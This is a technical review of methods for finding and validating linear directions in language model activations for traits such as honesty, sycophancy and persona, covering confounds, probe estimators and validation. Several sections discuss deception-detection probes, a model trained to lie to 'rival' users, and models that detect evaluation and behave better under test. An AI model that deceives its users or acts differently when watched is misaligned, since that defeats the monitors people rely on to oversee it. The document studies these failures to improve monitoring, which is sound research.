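# Finding and validating directions in language model activations for high-level orientations

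## Directions in activations, and what makes an orientation different from a task

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers can record the numbers at any layer. Broad features of the model's behaviour, such as whether it answers honestly, flatters the user or plays a villain, often seem to line up with directions in the space of these numbers, just as north is a direction on a map. With a reliable honesty direction, a developer could monitor honesty by measuring how far the model's internal state lies along it, and could push the state along it to get more honest answers without retraining. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) report in *Representation Engineering* that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find a candidate direction. It is harder to show that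 a direction labelled "honesty" has to do with honesty and that the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Activations and the residual stream

Models work on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. For each token the model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, known as the token's embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several units, the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector on its own. Leaving out a normalisation step, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update as

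h′ = h + attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth a token's vector equals its embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

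An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, it has 3,584. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) averages that model's layer-20 activations over all the tokens of a response to get one vector per response. Single entries have no fixed meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is a good reason to look for directions rather than interpret single entries.

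### Projection, cosine and removal

A direction is a vector v of length 1. Most of the arithmetic in this field consists of three operations, which can be shown in two dimensions. The example here uses v = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and an activation h = (2, 1).

The projection h·v measures how far the activation h lies along the direction v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If v were an honesty direction, 2.0 would be the honesty reading.

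Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so that only the angle counts. The length of h is √5 ≈ 2.24, and the cosine is 2.0 / 2.24 ≈ 0.89. Doubling h to (4, 2) doubles the projection and leaves the cosine alone. Researchers mostly use the cosine to compare two directions with each other: 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular, −1 opposite. In 3,584 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 between two trait directions is far outside chance, small as it looks. (That yardstick assumes vectors that spread evenly in all directions. Real activations bunch along some of them, which pushes ordinary cosines up.)

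Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v: h − (h·v)v = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of the result on v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. In a 3,584-dimensional activation, removal sets the component along v to zero and leaves the 3,583 dimensions perpendicular to v unchanged.

The cosine between two vectors depends on the scale of the axes, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss at length in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by three turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Rotations leave the cosine unchanged. A difference between two activations and the weights of a classifier look identical in code, but they change differently under this stretch. The first entry of the difference is tripled, while the first entry of the weights must be divided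 by three to keep the classifier's answers the same. Comparing the two by cosine therefore assumes a geometry that does not come from the data.

This report repeatedly uses AUROC to evaluate detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two honest answers project at 3 and 1 and two dishonest ones at 2 and 0, the honest answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

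### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions is only worthwhile if models store concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Even in word embeddings, the pattern was inconsistent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

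The survey separates a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why. Linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". The information was in the activations all along, but the researchers first described it wrongly, which is also a risk for anyone looking for an "honesty" direction.

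The best-known exception to representing a feature with a single direction is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Their interventions indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. A single direction can't keep all seven days distinct and in circular order. For example, projecting the circle onto the line through Monday and the centre puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. The feature is still linear in a looser sense, because the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane.

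A later test also complicates the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of weekdays in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta et al. conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Moving an activation halfway between two clusters of real activations therefore need not give it a meaning halfway between theirs.

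Other exceptions include numbers, which can lie on a spiral, and relations such as company to chief executive, for which researchers found no linear form. An orientation could easily be an exception too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a linear probe returns the single most predictive direction even when the concept spans several dimensions. Two probes fitted to different datasets can then differ even though each captures part of the concept.

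### Tasks and orientations

The clearest successes with directions involve tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, prompts that listed words with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then scrambled the answers in the prompts so that the examples showed no rule. On these scrambled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this over many tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest effect. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

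Adding a function vector at layer 9, with no examples in the prompt, raised GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only items that the model gets right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

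The antonym vector must trigger a procedure that later layers carry out, because it cannot be a fixed step from each word to its opposite. If adding v took "hot" to "cold", adding it again would have to take "cold" back to "hot". Then 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The need for later layers fits the finding that the vector loses most of its effect when added late. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to models that take images, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to negated sentences.

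Todd and colleagues could score the prose experiment by checking whether the word "cold" appeared. An orientation, meaning a broad stance, trait or persona, has no such simple test. Sycophancy may show as praise for a weak poem, agreement with a false medical claim, or backing down when the user seems displeased, and these share no words. So researchers write a rubric and have a judge apply it. Izawa and colleagues studied six traits, including sycophancy, "evil" and humour, and had a second language model score 200 responses per trait from 0 to 100. To test such a judge, Geng and colleagues asked human annotators which of two opposite traits each of 100 responses expressed. The annotators agreed with one another 76% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them 73% of the time. This is respectable agreement, but it still adds a lot of noise to every later measurement.

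Defining the orientation also takes care. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes. Checking answers against an encyclopedia tests truthfulness but not honesty, because it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

Orientations also occur together with other features, such as writing style. Izawa and colleagues traced persona to three attention heads in a single layer, in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that those heads mainly change style and have little effect on factual content. A "sycophancy" direction might therefore largely represent gushing prose. Separating sycophancy from style depends largely on the choice of contrasting examples.

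The role the model is playing matters just as much. Unlike a word's antonym, which stays the same in any conversation, what counts as factual along a fitted direction evidently depends on that role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B on plain yes/no questions, then told the model that it was opposite day. Within a few exchanges, false answers projected further along the direction than true ones. An "ethics" direction also flipped. The first factuality direction might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included. The new direction held steady for general science questions. But after they replayed a conversation about a particular topic, such as whether the model has conscious experience,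 the direction still inverted for questions about that topic.

### What "the model has an honesty direction" can mean

The methods grew out of work with more modest aims. In the mid-2010s Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of neural networks to see what information each layer held. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. They separated examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, took the direction across the boundary, and measured how sensitive the network's prediction was to it. Researchers had early doubts about probing because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, a probe can score well by memorising words. They added control tasks with random labels, and Elazar and colleagues began deleting the probe's direction to see whether performance fell. In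 2023 Zou and colleagues grouped methods for reading and controlling representations under the name representation engineering, and listed four kinds of evidence: correlation, manipulation, removal, and recovery after removal.

The statement that a model has a direction for honesty can mean three different things. The orientation may be readable, meaning that projections of activations onto the direction separate honest from dishonest answers. It may be steerable, meaning that adding a multiple of the direction while the model writes makes its answers more honest. Or the model may use the direction, meaning that activations along it cause the model's answers to be honest or dishonest even without steering.

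In practice, one of these claims can hold when another fails. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-70B distinguished activations under a code heading from those under a reasoning heading with an AUROC of 1.000. But the probe's direction was poor at suppressing tool use on 200 maths problems. Average use was 1.235 with that direction, compared with 0.235 with a difference of group means of the same length. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably switched the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not erase their ability to control which language they used, so the direction was at most one of several means of control.

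A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has three entries, (1, 1, 0) for honest answers and (0, 0, 0) for dishonest ones, and later layers compute an honesty score by adding the second and third entries. The direction (1, 0, 0) separates the two groups perfectly, but adding or removing it doesn't change the score. The direction (0, 0, 1) steers well but can't separate the groups, because the third entry is zero in both. Their combination, (1, 0, 1) scaled to length 1, separates the groups perfectly because of its first entry and steers because of its third. Removing it from an honest answer's activation halves the score from 1 to 0.5, because the subtraction makes the third entry negative. The direction therefore passes the tests of separation, steering and removal, even though the model's honesty score depends only on the second entry without intervention.

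Papers differ on how much evidence is needed to say that a model uses a representation. Lee and colleagues count a readable representation as used if a specified change to it produces the matching change in output, a standard that (1, 0, 1) would meet. Joshi and colleagues require more. They hold that successful steering establishes a control handle, and that calling it the model's representation of honesty adds the claim that it is a variable in the model's own computation. To support that claim, they want the effect to transfer to other data, be specific to the concept, and fit with the rest of what the model computes. The stricter standard is the right one for safety work, because a monitor has to track the computation that produces the model's own behaviour. Papers often leave unclear which claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers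 and found that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, often because of a verb like "encodes".

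## Choosing examples that isolate the orientation

Every method for finding a direction starts from a contrast set, two groups of examples that should differ only in the orientation. The method picks up whatever separates the groups. If the honest examples are also shorter, the "honesty" direction will partly measure length. In practice, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out, the groups often also differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing.

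### How a confound gets into a direction

Suppose every activation has the form

c + s·a + f·b,

plus some noise. The vector c is common to all examples. The number s is 1 if the example shows the orientation and 0 if it doesn't. The number f is 1 if the example has some particular format, say multiple choice, and 0 otherwise. The vectors a and b are what the orientation and the format add to the activation, and the researcher wants a.

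If s and f always coincide, the first group averages c + a + b and the second averages c, so the difference in means is a + b. Collecting more examples of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of a + b.

The remedy is to cross the two factors, using all four combinations in equal numbers. Half of each group then has the format. The averages are c + a + b/2 and c + b/2, and their difference is a. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up. If the orientation has a different effect in each format, the crossed difference is the average of the two.)

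Most real contrast sets fall in between. If a share p of the first group and a share q of the second have the format, the difference in means is a + (p − q)b. Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and the format vector b is perpendicular to a and three times as long. In units of a's length, the difference in means has a component of 1 along a and 2.4 along b, so its cosine is 0.38 with the orientation and 0.92 with the format. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the same effect in a language model. When about 90% of the contrast set shared one topic, the difference in means had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's own direction.

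The direction a + b still separates the original groups perfectly, so it will also score well on new examples of the same kind. Conflict cases, which have either the orientation or the format but not both, can expose the problem. With the lengths above, projecting onto a + b gives 1 for an example with only the orientation and 9 for one with only the format. This reverses the correct ranking, so the AUROC on these cases falls below 0.5.

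### Answer letters and instructions

Multiple-choice pairs seem to be the most tightly controlled design. Each prompt contains a question with two options, (A) and (B), one of which matches the orientation. Researchers append the matching letter to one copy of the prompt and the other letter to a second copy, then record the activation at the letter in each copy. The question, topic and length are the same in both copies, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one activation from the other.

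The answer letter doesn't cancel, so if (A) were always the sycophantic option, the result would be a direction for the token "A". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter went with the answer that matched the orientation. They built steering vectors from 40 datasets for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Even with the letters balanced, the vector for a dataset about accepting correction worked better when the matching answer was B, and the vector for a dataset about self-awareness worked better when it was A. On several datasets, steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Tan and colleagues note that further balancing can't fix the dependence on the letter. Balancing removes the letter's average contribution to the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently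 depending on the letter.

A single letter is also very different from a conversation. For open-ended text, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) has the model write both responses in each pair, so it has to be made to behave in two opposite ways. This is usually done with a system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the conversation starts. In *Persona Matters* (2026), one system prompt encourages a trait and another encourages its opposite, and the model answers the same 20 questions under both. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response, and only those with at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence stay in the set. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly filters by judge score across 240 traits.

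This design holds the questions constant and ensures that the responses show the trait. But the instruction stays in context before every word of the response, so the direction may represent "the system prompt asked for this" or obedience to an odd request. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calculates how often the instruction and the behavior match for honesty. If half the examples have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and the model lies at rate d₁ under the first and d₂ under the second, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a fraction ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂] of cases. With d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.7, that is 80%.

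Filtering raises this figure to 100% by removing the responses in which the model disobeyed, which are the only examples where instruction and behaviour differ. The more of these are removed, the harder it is to tell which of the two a direction follows. Probes can detect the instruction even when the behaviour is the same. Jayabahu inserted prewritten responses that made no claim, true or false, and probes could still distinguish the two instructions using the activations over those responses.

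Two variations reduce the problem. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes one vector from cases where the model has a trait and another from cases where the user has it, then subtracts the second from the first. Words that go with the trait in both framings should largely cancel. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt describes a character called Alex in the third person, and the model continues a text that begins "If Alex...". The prompt doesn't instruct the model to be evil, but its description of an evil Alex is still full of words about causing harm.

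### Stories, and emotion without emotion words

For emotions, researchers often have one model write stories and record the activations of another as it reads them. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. Every emotion occurs with every topic, so topic can't explain differences in activations between emotions, but vocabulary still can, because stories about grief tend to contain words like "grief" and "mourning".

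*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cleans its emotion vectors by removing the main dimensions along which 40 neutral stories vary. This removes general features of language but is unlikely to remove the effect of emotion words, which neutral stories rarely contain. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) bars the emotion's name and its direct synonyms from all 2,875 of its stories.

To test how much explicit emotion words matter, Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compared 80 passages that use them, such as "I was devastated", with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone. One scene describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and, across from it, a photo and a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three topic areas, and 96 neutral scenes cover the same topics. Keeman ran all of these texts through six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

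A linear probe told emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. Identifying the right emotion out of eight was harder in the scenes, which had no emotion keywords, than in texts that did. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC fell from 0.999 on the keyword texts to 0.933 on the scenes, while in the base version of Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 1.000 to 0.989. Probes trained on the keyword texts also transferred less well to the scenes (0.81 to 0.94) than probes trained on the scenes did to the keyword texts (0.92 to 0.96). Probes trained on texts with keywords such as "devastated" therefore seem to partly learn the words themselves.

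Keeman's probe separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly, but it might have been detecting that the emotional scenes were more vivid. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 neutral scenes that matched the emotional ones in sensory detail, length and sentence structure. The probe classified none of them as emotional and gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being so.

These results rule out simple keyword spotting, but even without emotion words, a scene's vocabulary can suggest an emotion, as "urn" suggests grief. In the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the emotional-versus-neutral signal reached its ceiling by layer 3 or 4 of 32, which is early for a model to have processed a scene's meaning. Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of emotion words. A harder test would be to train a classifier on the scenes' words and check whether the probe outperforms it. *Sycophantic Anchors*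 (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for sycophancy. Another problem is that one person wrote all the scenes. When Keeman tested whether scenes of the same emotion cluster together across topics, none of 48 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but with so few scenes per topic, the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting most of the effects observed.

Keeman wants keyword-free scenes to become a standard check on claims about emotion in language models, alongside the existing keyword-rich datasets. This check covers emotion that a model reads about. For emotion that a model expresses, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* also keeps emotion words out of the input texts and attributes any remaining difference in activations to the emotion mechanism. But the guidance about which emotion to express still differs, so obedience to an instruction is again a confound.

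### Keeping the words or the question the same

A stricter way to control for vocabulary is to use the same response in both conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generate a response under a neutral system prompt, then ran the model on that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the activations over the response must come from the description. The descriptions still differ in wording and sometimes in length. Nadaf also stresses that running the model on text attributed to a reckless speaker doesn't show that the model would act recklessly.

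Researchers can avoid instructions altogether by using naturally occurring behaviour. In studies of capitulation, a form of sycophancy, the model gives a correct answer, the user says that it is wrong, and the model either holds firm or backs down. Comparing all cases of each outcome would confound capitulation with question difficulty, since a model probably backs down more easily when it was unsure to begin with. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore compares the two outcomes within the same question, using 568 questions and four types of pushback in five wordings each. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that labelling replies by searching them for the correct answer underestimates capitulation by 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other, because a model often mentions the correct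 answer as it backs down.

Matching responses within a question controls for whatever is constant across that question, but not for other things that vary between responses. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows this for correctness. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For each question that produced both correct and incorrect answers, Lu kept one of each and had the model judge whether each was correct. The critical cases are correct answers that the model rejects and incorrect answers that it endorses.

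Lu fitted a direction for correctness by taking the mean within-question difference between correct and incorrect answers. When correctness and the model's endorsement disagreed, this direction mostly tracked endorsement. Lu fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other, then swapped the subjects, for all four models. In all eight tests, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

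Lu next crossed correctness with self-judgement. If A, B, C and D are the mean activations for correct-endorsed, correct-rejected, wrong-endorsed and wrong-rejected answers, the two crossed directions are

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2,

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2.

The sum of the two directions is A − D, the direction a researcher would get from examples where self-judgement and correctness always agree. The self-judgement direction scored above chance on the other subject in all eight tests (AUROC 0.572 to 0.928). The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight (0.167 to 0.441), so in these conflict cases it still tended to rank the answers the model endorsed higher.

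Crossing should have prevented that, according to the simple algebra. It may have failed because Lu crossed a yes/no label, while self-judgement comes in degrees. If the model endorses its correct answers more firmly than its wrong ones, A − C still contains some self-judgement. So crossing works only as well as the researcher can measure the confound. Lu advises checking any correctness probe on cases where correctness and the model's own judgement disagree.

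### Evaluation awareness and the look of a benchmark

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better in tests than in use. Much of the evidence that models can tell comes from linear probes that separate test prompts from ordinary user requests. Test prompts mostly come from benchmarks, and benchmarks have a rigid layout, so s and f nearly coincide. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four sets of prompts:

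- questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, in their usual layout;
- opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue, as casual test prompts;
- opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots;
- ShareGPT requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The raw ShareGPT requests had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova sampled the requests to match the benchmark lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of those two sets. A standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ShareGPT requests. A second probe learned from all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The figures are the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

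| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | ShareGPT requests | ShareGPT in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe flagged nearly every ordinary request that was rewritten to look like a benchmark item, and it missed every casual test prompt. It flagged almost none of the requests rewritten in an academic tone with their original layout, so the flags were due to layout rather than formality. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in answers when rewriting the requests. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, so leaving the answers in would have hidden part of the effect.

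This is strong evidence against the standard probe. The second probe's success is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context, but every deployment prompt, in either format, began as a ShareGPT request, and no test prompt did. The probe may therefore have learned what ShareGPT requests are about. Devbunova calls the casual test prompts a proxy, and the first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it in the benchmark, hardly looks like a test. A probe should easily distinguish such lines from chatbot requests even if it has learned nothing about testing. Training the probe on some datasets and testing it on entirely different ones would help to settle what it detects.

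Devbunova recommends that researchers control benchmark layout when they design the experiment, and warns against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of awareness. Using many wordings for each side also helps, provided that researchers don't treat every pairing of wordings as independent. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combines six evaluation wordings with six deployment wordings, which gives 36 contrasts from only 12 wordings. Treating the contrasts as independent draws inflates the study's reliability coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629.

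### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A developer might want to fit a truth probe on conversations where the model is honest, then use it to detect when the model lies. In those training conversations, the true answer is always the same as the answer the situation calls for. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that the letter isn't another confound.

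On ally trials, the labels for "the true bit" and "the prescribed answer" are identical, so fitting a probe to either one produces the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the sum rule, its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. The truth was still readable from the same activations, since a new probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had a truth AUROC of 1.000. The new probe was trained on 700 examples, against roughly 350 for the first, and there was no comparison at equal size, so the gain may not come entirely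 from separating the labels.

A probe fitted on aliased labels doesn't always go wrong. Two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit had ally-fitted probes with truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. But we can't tell from the labels in advance whether a probe will go wrong. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared probes fitted under two different system prompts. Both were 100% accurate on the second prompt's ally trials, but their truth AUROCs on its rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080.

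The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe might just be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this by making Gemma-2-9B infer the bit from a comparison of two quantities. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model reliably lied to rivals when it had to infer the bit.

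A similar problem arose earlier in work on plain statements. As Jayabahu recounts, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a truth direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. They also found that adding negated sentences separates the two.

Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, and varying the output symbol independently of its meaning. When comparing prompts or models, researchers should report scores from one fixed probe alongside scores from probes refitted for each condition. They should also report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, which exposes models that always give the same reply. Token positions should correspond across chat formats. The first recommendation is the hardest to follow because it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone,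 and a developer who has not yet caught the model in a lie may have none.

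## Computing a direction from the examples

Researchers run the model on every example in the contrast set and record one activation for each. This gives two clouds of points in activation space, and several methods can compute a single direction from them. The methods often give different directions, because some use only the centres of the clouds while others also use their shape.

### Four estimators

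Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the examples that show the orientation, and μ₋ the mean of those that don't. The difference in means is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

It has no settings to tune, and it ignores how the examples scatter around their means.

Logistic regression trains a probe instead. The probe gives an activation h the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

of showing the orientation. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until −log(probability of the correct label) is small on average, usually with an added penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. The direction is w, scaled to length 1. This is closer to the difference in means than it looks. If training starts from w = 0 with two groups of equal size, every example gets p = 0.5, and the first step of gradient descent moves w exactly along δ. Later steps give more weight to the examples that the probe gets most wrong, and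 w turns away from δ. A large penalty keeps it close.

Some penalty is necessary because, in 3,584 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always split 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the scatter explicitly. It assumes that both groups scatter around their means in the same way, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The direction is

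w = Σ⁻¹δ,

which maximises (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw), the squared gap between the group means divided by the variance within the groups. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network that simulates particle collisions, puts the contrast simply: the difference in means looks for the direction in which the means are farthest apart, while LDA's criterion also keeps the spread of each group small.

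The fourth method needs matched pairs, such as two answers to the same question. It computes the difference dᵢ = hᵢ₊ − hᵢ₋ for each pair, then finds the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ(v·dᵢ)². This is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they are largest overall. (Researchers also compute principal components across the mean activations of many personas, to map the personas rather than to isolate one trait.) When the pairs all differ in roughly the same way, v is close to the mean difference δ. When they don't, v can be perpendicular to δ. For example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have mean (1, 0), but their squared projections add up to 2 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so v is (0, 1). Subtracting the mean from the differences first, a routine step in most software, makes this problem worse because it removes what the pairs have in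 common. The sign of v is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which end corresponds to honesty.

### Patterns and filters

LDA's weights can differ from the direction in which the model stores the concept, even when LDA's assumptions hold and no other linear method separates the groups better. A two-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose the groups differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so δ = (1, 0). Within each group both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then

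Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

so w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from δ.

An example's score along δ is its first coordinate. The group means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the separation is 1.0 standard deviations. The score along w is x₁ − 0.8x₂. The means are still 1 apart, because the groups have the same average x₂, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, and the separation is 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. The second coordinate can't distinguish the groups by itself, and it helps only because it shares noise with the first, so subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of that noise.

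Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish an activation pattern, which shows where a signal appears in the measurements, from an extraction filter, which shows how to combine the measurements to recover it. In one example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second recording from the first, so the two weights are equal in size. A surgeon who treated those weights as a map of the brain function might cut in the wrong place. In another example, the filter puts twice as much weight on an uninformative channel as on the informative one.

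Multiplying a linear filter by the covariance matrix converts it back into a pattern. For LDA this gives Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. In the example above, Σ × (1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ.

The difference between the filter and the pattern matters most when someone adds the direction to an activation. A step of length 1 along the filter changes the first coordinate by 0.78 and the second by −0.62, and the change in the second coordinate has whatever effect that coordinate has in later layers. Making the probe more accurate can widen the angle between the filter and the pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that filters rotate further from the pattern as the noise correlation grows, while the pattern does not change. In the example, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 widens the angle to 43.5 degrees and increases the separation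 to 3.2 standard deviations.

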